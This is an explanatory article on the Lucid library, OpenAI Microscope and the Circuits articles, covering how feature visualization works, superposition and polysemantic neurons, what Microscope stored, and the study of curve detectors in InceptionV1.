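# Lucid, OpenAI Microscope and the stalling of vision-model interpretability

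## What were Lucid, OpenAI Microscope and the Circuits thread?

Lucid, OpenAI Microscope and the Circuits thread were three linked projects for studying what goes on inside neural networks that recognise images. Lucid, which Google released in 2018, was a software library for drawing pictures of what a given part of a network responds to. Microscope, which OpenAI put online in 2020, was a public catalogue of such pictures. The Circuits thread was a series of articles, published in the online journal *Distill* in 2020 and 2021, that used the pictures to explain, piece by piece, how one image model works. The same small group, centred on Chris Olah, produced all three.

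The projects belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal parts and the connections between them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) calls the Circuits thread the "original project" of that field. The field has since grown, but mostly through work on language models. Olah and some colleagues turned to those models from 2021, *Distill* paused, and Lucid's code is now an unmaintained archive. People still disagree about why work on image models slowed and whether the state of the tools contributed.

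### From pixels to a car detector

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and gives a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as beagle, teapot or sports car. Its decisions come from a network with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than from rules that someone wrote. A training procedure makes small changes to the weights, using a very large set of labelled photographs, until the right labels tend to get the highest probabilities. The most important classifier here is InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which Google published in 2014. It was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose labels include about a hundred breeds of dog, and this unusual number of dog labels affected what the network learned.

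The network's first layer takes the image's pixels, and each later layer takes the output of the one before. Most of the layers are convolutional, which means that each detector applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image and produces a map of where its pattern occurs. Researchers in this line of work call these detectors neurons, and InceptionV1 has around 10,000. A neuron "fires" when its output is high.

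One neuron can serve as an example throughout. OpenAI's *Microscope* announcement offers it as the sort of claim a researcher might make: neuron 447 in the layer called mixed4c is a car detector, and the network builds it from a wheel detector (neuron 373 in the layer before) and a window detector (neuron 237 in the same earlier layer). To work out the car neuron's output at a spot (x, y), the network takes a small square of the wheel map and of the window map around that spot, multiplies every value by a weight, adds everything up, and replaces a negative total with zero:

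car(x, y) = max(0, b + Σ u(i, j) · wheel(x+i, y+j) + Σ v(i, j) · window(x+i, y+j) + terms for other neurons)

Here i and j run over the square, b is a constant, and u and v are two grids of weights from training. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the opening article of the Circuits thread, reports that the car neuron responds to wheels at the bottom of its square and windows at the top. So the wheel weights, u, have their large positive values near the bottom, and the window weights, v, have theirs near the top. A photograph with windows above wheels gives a large total, but the total is small when the wheels are above the windows, because neither part lines up with its large weights. The formula is slightly simplified, because many neurons in InceptionV1 do this sum in two steps. Olah and colleagues multiply the weights from the two steps together to get one readable grid,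 which they acknowledge ignores one of the cut-offs at zero.

The wheel, the window and the car are features, meaning properties of the input that the network represents. A single neuron often represents a single feature, but it need not. Olah and colleagues define a feature as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons in a layer, with the single neuron as the simplest case. Features and the weights that join them make a circuit, and the wheel-window-car group is a small one. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk for AI researchers, Olah compares this work to recovering source code from a compiled program, with features as the variables and weights as the instructions. The car detector is then defined in terms of windows, wheels and, Olah adds, a car body. Researchers can check the wheel detector's definition in the same way by going back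 a layer.

Circuits can be read as long as each neuron stands for one thing, but many neurons seem not to. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. The best-known example, neuron 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1, fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such neurons quickly make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections that nobody can consider separately.

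Olah and colleagues drew an explanation from the car detector. The network builds a clean car neuron in mixed4c, but in the next layer it spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mostly seem to detect dogs. They called this superposition, which means storing more features than there are neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. This is possible because a space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are *almost* at right angles. If cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph, a little overlap between their directions does almost no harm, and the network needs one fewer neuron. In his talk, Olah describes a toy network that packs five features into two dimensions in this way, provided that each feature is rare enough.

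People often confuse polysemanticity, which can be observed, with superposition, which is a hypothesis about its cause. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* emphasizes this distinction and cites Microscope for examples of polysemanticity, such as neurons that fire for both "poetry" and "dice".

If superposition is the cause, the remedy is to separate the features, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations (the list of all its neurons' outputs) as a sum of entries from a large dictionary of directions. Its training rewards accurate reproduction of the original activations and penalises using many entries at once. Applied to the layer after mixed4c, a successful sparse autoencoder would have an entry for "car" and separate entries for the dogs, although no single neuron there means "car". Sparse autoencoders came into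 use after the Circuits articles, mainly for language models. The approach became so dominant that few interpretability tools today work with neurons at all, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) observe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*.

In October 2026 Cammarata, one of the people who found the car circuit, withdrew the interpretation of it. Cammarata writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the spread of the car feature into dog neurons was the only circuit of its kind the group ever showed, and that nothing later in the network recovers the supposedly hidden car feature. The cat-and-car neuron instead responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). This contradicts *Zoom In*, which had ruled out a shared feature based on the neuron's picture.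 Other researchers agree with Cammarata only in part. Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, accepts that some neurons have more unified meanings than people had thought, but still considers superposition more likely true than not. The objection concerns what happens to the car feature after mixed4c, not the wheels and windows that go into the car neuron.

### The library, the catalogue and the articles

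Lucid was the first of the three. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) announced the library on behalf of the Google Brain team on 6 March 2018, alongside a *Distill* article of the same name. Lucid grew out of DeepDream, the 2015 program whose psychedelic pictures of dogs and eyeballs had become a minor art movement, and its tutorial calls it "a kind of spiritual successor" to that program. DeepDream exaggerated whatever a network found in a picture, whereas Lucid let a researcher pick a neuron and generate an image that makes it fire strongly, a technique called feature visualization. With such an image, a person can say that the floppy-ear detector fired; Olah and Satyanarayan note that the best one can say otherwise is that "neuron 538 fired a little bit". Google also supplied notebooks that ran in a web browser, so a newcomer could reproduce the article's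 images by clicking a button. *Welcome to Lucent's documentation!* (Lieberum), the manual for a later version of the library that runs on different underlying software, credits the original code to Olah, Ludwig Schubert "and many others". The original was last changed in February 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects.

Microscope, a website launched in April 2020, let people look at neurons without running any code. It had ready-made pictures, all generated with Lucid, for every significant layer and neuron of a handful of well-known vision models. (OpenAI's announcement gives the number as eight in one place and nine in another.) It also showed real images from the training data that went with each neuron. Schubert, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter were the main contributors, with help from Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh and Olah. OpenAI's reasons for building it were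 practical. Generating pictures for a whole network could take hundreds of GPU hours, and looking up a neuron took seconds, while generating its picture again took minutes. Each neuron also had its own web address, so researchers at different institutions could be sure they were discussing the same one. This mattered because five versions of InceptionV1 were in circulation. KDnuggets' *OpenAI Open Sources Microscope and the Lucid Library to Visualize Neurons* (2020), published that month, presents Lucid as part of the same release, but the library had already been public for two years.

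The Circuits thread opened on 10 March 2020 with *Zoom In*, and eight more articles followed. The plan was to go through InceptionV1 neuron by neuron, trying to understand each one and its connections. *Distill* called the format a thread because it was looser than a normal journal paper, with short articles, invited criticism and an open chat channel where outsiders could propose work. Olah and colleagues based the project on three claims that they labelled speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, the weights between features form circuits a person can understand, and similar features and circuits appear in different networks. They acknowledged that they had only anecdotal evidence for the third claim.

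Lucid generated the images, Microscope stored them, and the Circuits articles used them as evidence, along with the network's weights. Olah compares the images to variable names because they are useful labels that give some evidence about a neuron, but he says the real content of a circuit is in the weights. OpenAI also credits the quick look-up that Microscope allowed with helping the group discover kinds of neuron it had not expected.

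### The people

Olah worked at Google Brain for about four years, co-founded *Distill*, and then led interpretability research at OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who also worked at both companies and now heads the AI developer Anthropic, describes Olah as one of the first to attempt a systematic programme for understanding the inner workings of neural networks. Schubert and Carter had worked with Olah since his time at Google. ML Anthology's bibliography lists *Distill* papers by Schubert from 2017 onward, and by Carter with Schubert and Olah from 2018.

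*Zoom In*, published in March 2020, lists six authors, all affiliated with OpenAI, and describes their contributions in unusual detail. Olah began trying to explain neurons by their weights in 2018 and wrote most of the text. Goh extended the work and found the first recurring pattern in the circuits. Cammarata then extended it to much larger circuits and studied curve detectors, the neurons that respond to curved edges, in detail. Schubert analysed another family of neurons, which respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture. Petrov and Carter, with Schubert and Cammarata, built the software that everyone else used.

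Olah left OpenAI in December 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, where Carter later worked on interpretability. Cammarata stayed at OpenAI, where he started a project in 2023 to explain the neurons of language models automatically, and has since moved to Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. The group did not all leave together, but largely the same people had built the tools and used them, so a few departures could hurt both the tools and the research done with them.

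### Do good tools keep research alive?

OpenAI's reasons for building Microscope imply that a research field grows when looking at what it studies, in this case neurons, is quick and easy. Lucid had found an audience by the usual measures. Ecosyste.ms counts nearly 4,700 users of the code-hosting site GitHub who had bookmarked it and more than 650 who had copied it. *Zoom In* ends with a story that casts some doubt on the theory. In its account, microscopes "languished" for around fifty years before science took them up, and the change came with Robert Hooke's *Micrographia*, a book of drawings of what could be seen through one. Vision interpretability had both the instrument and something like Hooke's book, but most of the attention still went elsewhere.

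Some people cite the case as a counterexample to the belief that releasing good tools keeps a line of research alive. Whether they are right depends on the order of events. If the researchers left first and the software decayed because nobody remained to maintain it, the tools still worked when interest fell, and the counterexample holds. If the software broke first and newcomers gave up because they could not run it, the case supports that belief, because the research stalled for lack of maintenance. The departures and the software's decay could also both have followed from something else, such as the appeal of language models or the difficulty of polysemantic neurons. Some work on the subject continued. In 2024, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applied sparse autoencoders to the old network and found curve detectors that the study of single neurons had missed. Two years later,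 Cammarata was retraining the same architecture to see where its untidy last layers came from.

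## How did Lucid and Microscope show what a neuron responds to?

A researcher who wants to show that neuron 447 in mixed4c detects cars can gather evidence in two ways. One is to run many photographs through the network and keep those that make the neuron fire most strongly, which are called its dataset examples. The other is feature visualization, which constructs an image that makes the neuron fire, without starting from a photograph. Lucid was mainly a tool for feature visualization, and Microscope displayed the results of both methods.

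Most photographs of cars also contain a road, so the photographs that most activate a neuron may not reveal whether it responds to the car or the road. An image generated from scratch should contain only what raised the neuron's output. A main reason for the method, according to *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), is that it separates what makes a neuron fire from what merely appears alongside the cause. The article also described the procedure that Lucid made available to everyone the following year.

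### Building an image by gradient ascent

During training, the photographs stay fixed and the weights change. Feature visualization reverses this, so the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. For every pixel, a computer can calculate how much a small change in its red, green or blue value would raise or lower the neuron's output. The complete list of these numbers is the gradient. The program starts from random noise, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the output, recalculates the gradient and repeats:

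I_new = I_old + η · ∂L/∂I

Here I is the image, η is the step size, and L is the objective, the number that each step is meant to increase. For the car neuron, L could be the average of car(x, y) over all positions. Somewhere in the noise, a patch will look faintly like a window above a wheel. The gradient at that patch points towards changes that strengthen the resemblance, and after several hundred steps a person can see it.

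The choice of objective decides what the picture is a picture of. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe these options:

| Objective | What the program increases | What the picture shows |
|---|---|---|
| One position | The neuron's output at a single spot | One instance of the pattern |
| Whole neuron | The neuron's output at all positions | The pattern, repeated across the image |
| Direction | A weighted combination of neurons | What those neurons represent together |
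| Layer | The squared outputs of every neuron in a layer | Whatever already excites the layer, as in DeepDream |
| Class | The network's score for one label | The network's idea of, say, a sports car |

In the 2017 article and in Lucid's code, a "channel" is one detector applied at all positions, and a "neuron" is that detector at one position. Elsewhere in the Circuits work, "neuron" means the whole channel. Most of the published pictures use the channel objective. They look like wallpaper because, as *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) explains, every pixel is close to the centre of what some copy of the detector sees, so the image fills up with copies of the pattern.

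The network's last step, called softmax, converts its scores for all the labels into probabilities that add up to one. A program that makes a class picture by trying to raise the probability of "sports car" can therefore succeed by lowering the other labels' scores, without drawing much of a car. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better pictures by raising the class's score directly. They also mention that softmax may be hard to optimise through, and leave open which explanation is right.

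Directions let a researcher study neurons in combination. For example, adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron produced a black-and-white mosaic. But a layer with hundreds of neurons has infinitely many directions, and even random ones often produced images that seemed meaningful, though less often than single neurons did. Lucid could draw any direction a user specified, but it could not identify which ones were meaningful. In 2017 the three researchers wrote that they had "almost no clue" how to select them.

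### Why plain ascent produces noise

Following the gradient alone does not work, because the image fills with fine speckle that makes the neuron fire strongly but looks like nothing in particular. If the program runs long enough, some of the real pattern appears, but the speckle still dominates.

Part of the cause is the way these networks shrink an image as they process it. Many layers calculate an output only at every second position. Suppose a detector's window is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time. Along a row, every second pixel falls inside two windows and the pixels between them fall inside only one. In two dimensions, a pixel can fall inside one, two or four windows. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the gradients from each window that contains it, so some pixels get up to four times as much as their neighbours, for reasons unrelated to what the neuron detects. Over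 many steps this imprints a grid on the image. Pooling layers add to the problem because they often keep just the largest value in each small square, and only that value passes any gradient back.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert think this is an important part of the explanation, but say they do not fully understand the speckle. It also seems closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberate changes that cause a classifier to mislabel them. The network does respond to such patterns, even though they do not normally appear in photographs.

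Most research on feature visualization before Lucid was about suppressing the speckle. Some researchers blurred the image at every step or penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, but both methods also weakened genuine edges. Others used a second network, trained on real photographs, to restrict the search to realistic images. This gave the most lifelike results, but viewers could not tell which parts came from the network under study and which from the second. Lucid took a middle course, with two remedies that need no second network.

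The first remedy is to shift, resize and rotate the image by small random amounts before each step, so that the neuron has to fire despite these changes. This helps because moving a checkerboard of single pixels one pixel sideways puts every light square where a dark one was, so a pattern that suited the network's grid before the shift works against it afterwards. The same shift hardly changes a wheel forty pixels across. At each of 2,560 steps, the 2017 recipe pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16, resizes it by up to 5% in either direction, rotates it by up to five degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 and then crops off the padding. Shin has reproduced the technique for more than 1,500 units of InceptionV1 in *Feature Visualization*, an interactive website.

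Lucid's tutorial shows that the disturbances reduce how strongly the final image excites the neuron. For neuron 476 in layer mixed4a, the objective reached 2,420 after 512 steps with no disturbances, 1,853 when the program shifted the image by a couple of pixels at each step, and 1,151 with Lucid's default set of disturbances. These are single runs, but the readable picture made with the default set excited the neuron less than half as much as the noisy one made with no disturbances. A feature visualization is therefore roughly the strongest image the program could find that still works after a small disturbance, not the image that the neuron responds to most.

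### Waves instead of pixels

Lucid's second remedy is to treat the image as a sum of waves and adjust the amount of each wave instead of the pixels. Each wave has a frequency f, the number of times it repeats across the picture. Low frequencies make up broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies make up edges, fine texture and speckle. The Fourier transform converts an image into a list of coefficients, which give the amount of each wave, and the inverse transform converts the list back into an image. Lucid multiplies each coefficient by 1/f before it builds the picture.

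Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the whole problem, with both remedies in it, as follows:

z* = argmax_z E_τ [ L( τ( F⁻¹(w · z) ) ) ]

The program looks for the coefficients z that give the highest average objective. The scaling w is the 1/f factor, F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, τ is a random disturbance, and E_τ is the average over all such disturbances. The program approximates this average by drawing a new disturbance at each of thousands of steps. The finished picture is F⁻¹(w · z*).

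Multiplying by 1/f can slow changes in the fine waves by a factor of f², because 1/f can enter the calculation twice. The amount of a wave in the image is a = z/f. Suppose the gradient with respect to a is the same number, g, for a broad wave with f = 1 and a finer one with f = 8. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is g/f. Plain gradient ascent therefore changes z by η · g/f, which changes a by η · g/f².

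Lucid's recipe instead uses Adam, an optimizer that divides each gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. As long as the gradient keeps pointing the same way, z changes by about η at every step, whether the gradient is large or small. This cancels the first factor of 1/f and leaves only the second.

| | Change in the image, f = 1 | Change in the image, f = 8 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
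| Plain ascent | η · g | η · g / 64 | 64 |
| Adam | about η | about η / 8 | about 8 |

With equal gradients, the broad wave moves 64 times as far as the finer one under plain ascent and about 8 times as far under Adam, which the published recipe uses. In an image 128 pixels wide, the frequencies along a row run from 1 to 64, so with Adam the finest wave grows at about a sixty-fourth of the speed of the broadest. *Optimization Visualization* (ryanholbrook, 2021) gives a short adaptation of Lucid's code that shows the scaling. The scaling also softens the starting noise. The initial coefficients are small random numbers (the documentation of Lucent, the later version of the library, gives a standard deviation of 0.01), and dividing them by f produces vague blotches instead of something like television static.

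Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, so brightening a patch of sky means changing thousands of pixels together. Changing a few low-frequency Fourier coefficients can have the same effect. If neighbouring pixels are equally similar all over the image, the Fourier coefficients are uncorrelated with each other, and the scaling is meant to give the different frequencies roughly equal energy. The program can then adjust each coefficient without coordinating it with the rest. Mathematicians call this kind of change of coordinates preconditioning.

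Colours need the same treatment, because the red, green and blue values of a pixel also tend to rise and fall together. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert measured these correlations in the training photographs and had the program adjust three uncorrelated mixtures of the colours instead. In ryanholbrook's code, the first mixture changes red, green and blue by almost equal amounts (0.26, 0.27 and 0.27), so it controls brightness. The second shifts the balance between red and blue, and the third shifts the balance between green and the other two. A step of the same size changes brightness about 3.6 times as much as the red-blue balance and about 7.5 times as much as the green balance, so light and shade develop faster than strong colour. Finally, a sigmoid function squeezes every value into the range that a screen can display.

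Unlike blurring, this still allows fine detail, and a sharp edge forms if the gradient keeps pushing for it. The objective and its highest-scoring image stay the same, but the program reaches a different image. The objective has many separate peaks, and *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* explains that new coordinates enlarge the area from which the ascent reaches some peaks and shrink it for others.

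Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether their new coordinates led to different peaks or only sped up the ascent. Their pictures kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so the ascent had not finished. On the other hand, the new coordinates reduced the speckle even with every other remedy turned off. Progress was at least faster in the tutorial's figures, where 512 steps raised the response of neuron 2 in mixed4a to 809 with ordinary pixels and to 1,191 with scaled waves and uncorrelated colours. Random disturbances make the picture readable but lower the neuron's response, whereas the new coordinates do not seem to lower it. Lucid's developers write in one of its notebooks that they found the new coordinates so reliable that they turned them on by default.

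The recipe worked on the networks of its day, but Fel and colleagues found that it fails on newer and deeper ones, including vision transformers, however many disturbances they added. They suspected that the 1/f scaling no longer suppressed the fine, high-frequency waves enough. They used a vision transformer to make ten pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and averaged the strength of each frequency. The pictures had far more energy at high frequencies than real photographs do, which the researchers had not seen with older networks. They then fixed the strength of every wave at its average in natural images and let the program adjust only the phase, which is where the peaks and troughs fall. People recognise objects mainly by phase, so the program still controls most of what a viewer would identify. The drawback is that every picture now has the frequency profile of a typical photograph,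 whether or not that profile affects the network's response.

### How Lucid divided the work

Lucid consisted of five parts that a user could change independently: a collection of models, the objectives, the image parameterizations (pixels or waves), the transformations (the random disturbances) and a renderer that ran the ascent and displayed the result. The tutorial's first example takes one line of code once the model is loaded:

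`render.render_vis(model, "mixed4a_pre_relu:476")`

The model is a trained InceptionV1 from Lucid's collection. The text in quotation marks is the objective, and it names the layer and the neuron. The line sets no parameterization or transformations, so Lucid uses its defaults, and the renderer takes 512 steps. The "pre_relu" in the name means that the program uses the neuron's total before negative values become zero. This helps because a neuron with a negative total outputs zero, and a tiny change to the image leaves the output at zero. The gradient of that output would therefore be zero, and the program couldn't use it to adjust the image.

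Lucid users could add objectives together and optimize a single image for the sum. In the tutorial, the summed objective for neurons 476 and 465 reached 2,312. Optimized separately, the two neurons had reached 1,151 and 1,785, or 2,936 in total, so the single image reached nearly four-fifths of the total from two images. Comparing these totals is a quick but crude way to check whether two neurons respond to compatible things.

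Users could also ask for several pictures of the same neuron. The ascent normally produces one extreme example, which may show only one side of what the neuron detects. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert therefore had the program make a set of images at once, with an extra term in the objective that penalised similar textures. The program roughly described each image's texture by recording how strongly every pair of neurons fired in the same places. The single picture for neuron 143 in mixed4a had eyes and downward curves, and seemed to show the top of a dog's head. In the varied set, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the neuron responded to fur in general. The dataset examples broadly supported this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. But pushing the images to differ can also add features unrelated to the neuron, such as eyes.

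*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* took advantage of Lucid's separate parts by replacing the image itself. Its examples include a texture wrapped around a 3D model, which the program views from a new random angle at every step, and pictures drawn by a small network that turns positions into colours. The most useful example for interpretability is the semi-transparent image. A normal visualization of a detector at one position doesn't show which areas matter to the detector and which are filler. The semi-transparent version gives every pixel an opacity and puts a different random background behind the picture at each step. It then multiplies the objective by one minus the average opacity, which penalizes solid areas, so the parts the detector does not need become transparent.

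Activation atlases came a year after the library and were meant to show the combinations of neurons that a network actually uses. The *Distill* article *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) describes the procedure. The program runs a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and, for one random position in each, records the output of every neuron in a layer, perhaps 512 numbers. An algorithm called UMAP arranges the million lists on a flat map, with similar lists close together. The program then lays a grid over the map, averages the lists in each cell and draws each average with feature visualization. It maximizes (h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (|h| |v|)ⁿ, where v is the average and h is the layer's output for the picture in progress. This is the usual direction objective, h · v, multiplied n times by the cosine of the angle between h and v, so the picture has to match the proportions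 of the combination as well as its strength. Across the atlas for mixed4c, the pictures change from animal heads to fur, then to legs, then to bare ground and water. An atlas can show only what occurs in the sampled photographs, and a smooth path across the flat map may not be smooth in the original 512 dimensions. Users of Lucid's notebook for collecting the data also had to obtain their own copy of ImageNet.

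Lucid's developers described it in the README as research code, maintained by volunteers who could not provide much technical support.

### What Microscope held

An earlier version of Microscope was another Lucid notebook, which loaded ready-made sheets of pictures for the neurons in eight layers of InceptionV1 so that users did not have to wait for gradient ascent to run. The developers cautioned in the notebook that InceptionV1's neurons are unusually meaningful and that they did not know why, a caveat that also applies to Microscope. Because its neurons are unusually meaningful, InceptionV1 was bound to make a method that examines one neuron at a time look good.

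Microscope extended the idea to a group of networks that interpretability researchers often studied. OpenAI's own announcement was inconsistent about how many there were, and press reports repeated the inconsistency. InfoQ (2020), Synced's *OpenAI Puts CV Models Under Their Microscope* (2020) and The Next Web (2020) gave eight. VentureBeat, which also reported a total of millions of images, and Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Microscope To Better Understand Neural Networks* gave nine. Together, the reports name InceptionV1, ResNet v2, AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and a second AlexNet labelled "Places".

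A visitor chose a location in a network and a technique for looking at it, which OpenAI compared to pointing a microscope and attaching a lens. The location could be a layer or one of the hundreds of neurons inside it, and most techniques worked at only one of these levels. Feature visualization, for example, applied to a neuron but not to a layer. For a single neuron, the catalogue's techniques offered three main kinds of evidence:

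- an image produced by feature visualization;
- dataset examples, cropped to the part of the photograph that made the neuron fire;
- synthetic tuning curves, which plot the neuron's response to a family of artificial test images.

The tuning curves came from neuroscience, where researchers measure how a cell's response changes as they vary a stimulus, such as the angle of a line. The curves show how a neuron responds across a range of stimuli, while the other two kinds of evidence concentrate on what excites it most and give little idea of how it responds to anything else.

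The images on Microscope weren't hard to make, since the models and code were already public. OpenAI justified the website by the minutes it saved on each neuron and the GPU hours it saved on each network. Those savings are plausible. At one minute per neuron, running just one technique on InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons would take a computer about 170 hours, or a week. Each neuron also had a permanent link, so a reader who doubted a claim about the car detector could check the evidence immediately.

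OpenAI's website described the main value of the project as "providing persistent, shared artefacts" for comparing models over many years, in a passage quoted by Analytics India Magazine. OpenAI hoped that neuroscientists would use the catalogue too. According to Synced, David Ha, a researcher at Google Brain, took the idea of permanence further and imagined people in the distant future looking back at deep learning in a computer history museum.

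OpenAI planned to add models and techniques "in the coming months". One important addition, in March 2021, nearly a year after the launch, was CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained to match images with text. According to OpenAI's announcement, Microscope now had feature visualizations and dataset examples for every neuron in one large version of CLIP, along with a new kind of picture called the text feature visualization. OpenAI released the network's weights at the same time. The addition took substantial engineering. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) credits Michael Petrov with working alongside Gabriel Goh on the difficult task of moving the catalogue to different underlying software. A newcomer therefore could not easily have extended Microscope, even while its original engineers were available.

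### What a catalogue of pictures cannot do

Microscope contained only precomputed results. A visitor could look up the wheel, window and car neurons and see that the explanation of how they worked together was plausible. To test whether the wheel neuron actually contributes to the car neuron's output, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by setting the wheel neuron to zero, running photographs of cars through the network again and measuring how much the car neuron's output falls. This requires the network and code to run it, because stored pictures can't show the effect of the change.

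Work with activation atlases shows how much testing adds to a visualization. In the atlas for "great white shark", the researchers noticed something that looked like a baseball, and guessed that the network was confusing the red stitching with a shark's open mouth. The atlas could not confirm this. Carter (2019) reports in Google's announcement of the atlases that they tested the guess by pasting a patch of baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network changed its answer to "great white shark". Another atlas suggested that the network used noodles to tell a wok from a frying pan. OpenAI reports that adding noodles to the corner of an image fooled the network 45% of the time. This result supports the guess, but more than half of the attempts failed, and the atlas alone could not have shown how often the change would work.

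Microscope also contained only what its makers had thought to include. It could not have stored a picture for every pair of neurons or every direction, because InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons form about 50 million pairs and the number of possible directions is unlimited. Visitors could not upload a photograph to see which neurons it activated, or redraw a doubtful picture with different disturbances. Redrawing is often useful because the ascent begins from random noise and lays the picture out differently each time.

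Work on CLIP showed the weakness of organising a catalogue by neuron. OpenAI's researchers noticed that the network could often recognise that one of their own photographs came from San Francisco, and sometimes which neighbourhood it showed. They searched for a San Francisco neuron and did not find one. They concluded that the information was probably in a direction involving many neurons, or in some more complicated arrangement. Microscope had no page for either. Researchers needed a working version of Lucid, or a similar tool, to look for such a direction or to draw it once they had found it.

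## What did researchers find inside vision models?

The pictures on Microscope could suggest what a neuron detected, but they left much doubt. In the Circuits articles, the same group checked the pictures against photographs, artificial test images and the network's weights. Their best result, on ten neurons that detect curves, is convincing on most points. They examined the great majority of InceptionV1's other neurons briefly or not at all.

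### The three claims of *Zoom In*

Olah and colleagues modelled their claims about features, circuits and universality on three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought it useful to state a strong version of an idea even if it might also turn out to be wrong.

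In 2020, researchers disagreed about whether neural networks contain understandable features. Some took it for granted that they do. Others thought that image classifiers respond mostly to texture, or to patterns too faint for people to see, and that a supposed dog detector might only be detecting fur. Olah and colleagues argued that understandable features exist. They cited thousands of hours spent studying neurons and worked through three examples: curve detectors, detectors for a boundary between fine and coarse texture, and a neuron that responds to dog heads at any angle. Readers could not check the thousands of hours of study, so the argument depended on the examples.

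The claim that circuits are understandable also had three examples: the car circuit, a curve circuit and a circuit for dog heads that spans four layers. In the dog circuit, some neurons detect heads facing left and others detect heads facing right. The two groups stay separate for three layers, and each suppresses the other. Later neurons respond to a head facing either way. A neuron for a head with a neck responds only when the head is on the correct side. This surprised the researchers, because the network could have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. They argued that such explanations are falsifiable, since someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. They had not yet published that test for the dog circuit.

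Universality, the claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks, had the least support. The group had seen two simple early-layer features, curve detectors and the texture-boundary detectors, in four networks (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a version of ResNet), and in some networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. Earlier studies had found neurons in different networks whose outputs rise and fall together, but the outputs of a fur detector and a dog-body detector would do that too, even though they detect different things. To establish universality, the researchers would have had to find the same features over several layers of several networks, with the same pattern of weights between them.

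If this claim is true, a careful study of InceptionV1 is a start on something like a periodic table of visual features. Otherwise, it describes only one classifier from 2014, and researchers have to begin again with every new model.

### Ten neurons that detect curves

Curves made a good test case because they fall between two kinds of feature. Nearly everyone accepted that networks detect edges, and many people doubted that they detect eyes or cars. A computer can also draw curves to order. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied ten neurons in the layer mixed3b, each of which prefers a curve at a different angle, with a radius of around 60 pixels. They divided the statement "these neurons detect curves" into four claims:

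- curves themselves make the neurons fire, and not something that tends to accompany curves;
- the neurons respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures;
- the neurons have no important second function;
- the family as a whole covers every angle.

Feature visualization supports the first claim. It produced curves every time, even when the researchers added a term that rewarded varied images. But it could not rule out that the neurons also respond weakly to something quite different.

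To examine weaker responses, the researchers sampled photographs from across neuron 379's whole range of activation. Cammarata sorted more than 800 of them by hand, without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded, into curves, imperfect curves, curves at a very different angle and images with no curve. The neuron's responses separated these groups cleanly. Good curves at the right angle produced the strongest responses, and curves that were too flat or slightly turned produced weaker ones. Curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred angle pushed the neuron's total furthest below zero.

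But strong responses are very rare. The neuron fires in about 11% of cases, usually weakly, and Cammarata could see no curve in many of the images that produced weak responses. The researchers weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs, to estimate how much it contributes to the neuron's average output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output. The researchers attributed the rest to noise and labelling errors. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell a faint curve from an illusion.

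They supported this explanation with attribution, a way of finding which inputs caused a response. Multiplying the output of each neuron in the previous layer by its weight gives its exact contribution to the total, and feature visualization can then turn these contributions into a picture. Many of the photographs that most strongly activated neuron 379 showed clocks, and attribution could show whether the neuron was responding to a clock's round edge or to something else about it. In photographs that Cammarata had labelled as having no curve, attribution often revealed a faint one, and the researchers suggested that the neuron was better than a person at this task. The pictures are weaker evidence than they seem, because neuron 379's main inputs are themselves detectors of lines and simpler curves, so a picture made from their contributions is likely to contain curves.

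The tests with controlled images are more persuasive. When the researchers rotated photographs that excited one curve neuron, its response faded and the next neuron in the family began to fire. They also drew thin artificial curves at many angles and radii. Some produced responses 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average, and changing the colour made little difference. Sharp corners excited the neurons less, but the response grew as the researchers rounded a corner into an arc. Straight edges produced a partial response within a narrow range of angles, which makes sense if a straight line is a curve with an infinite radius.

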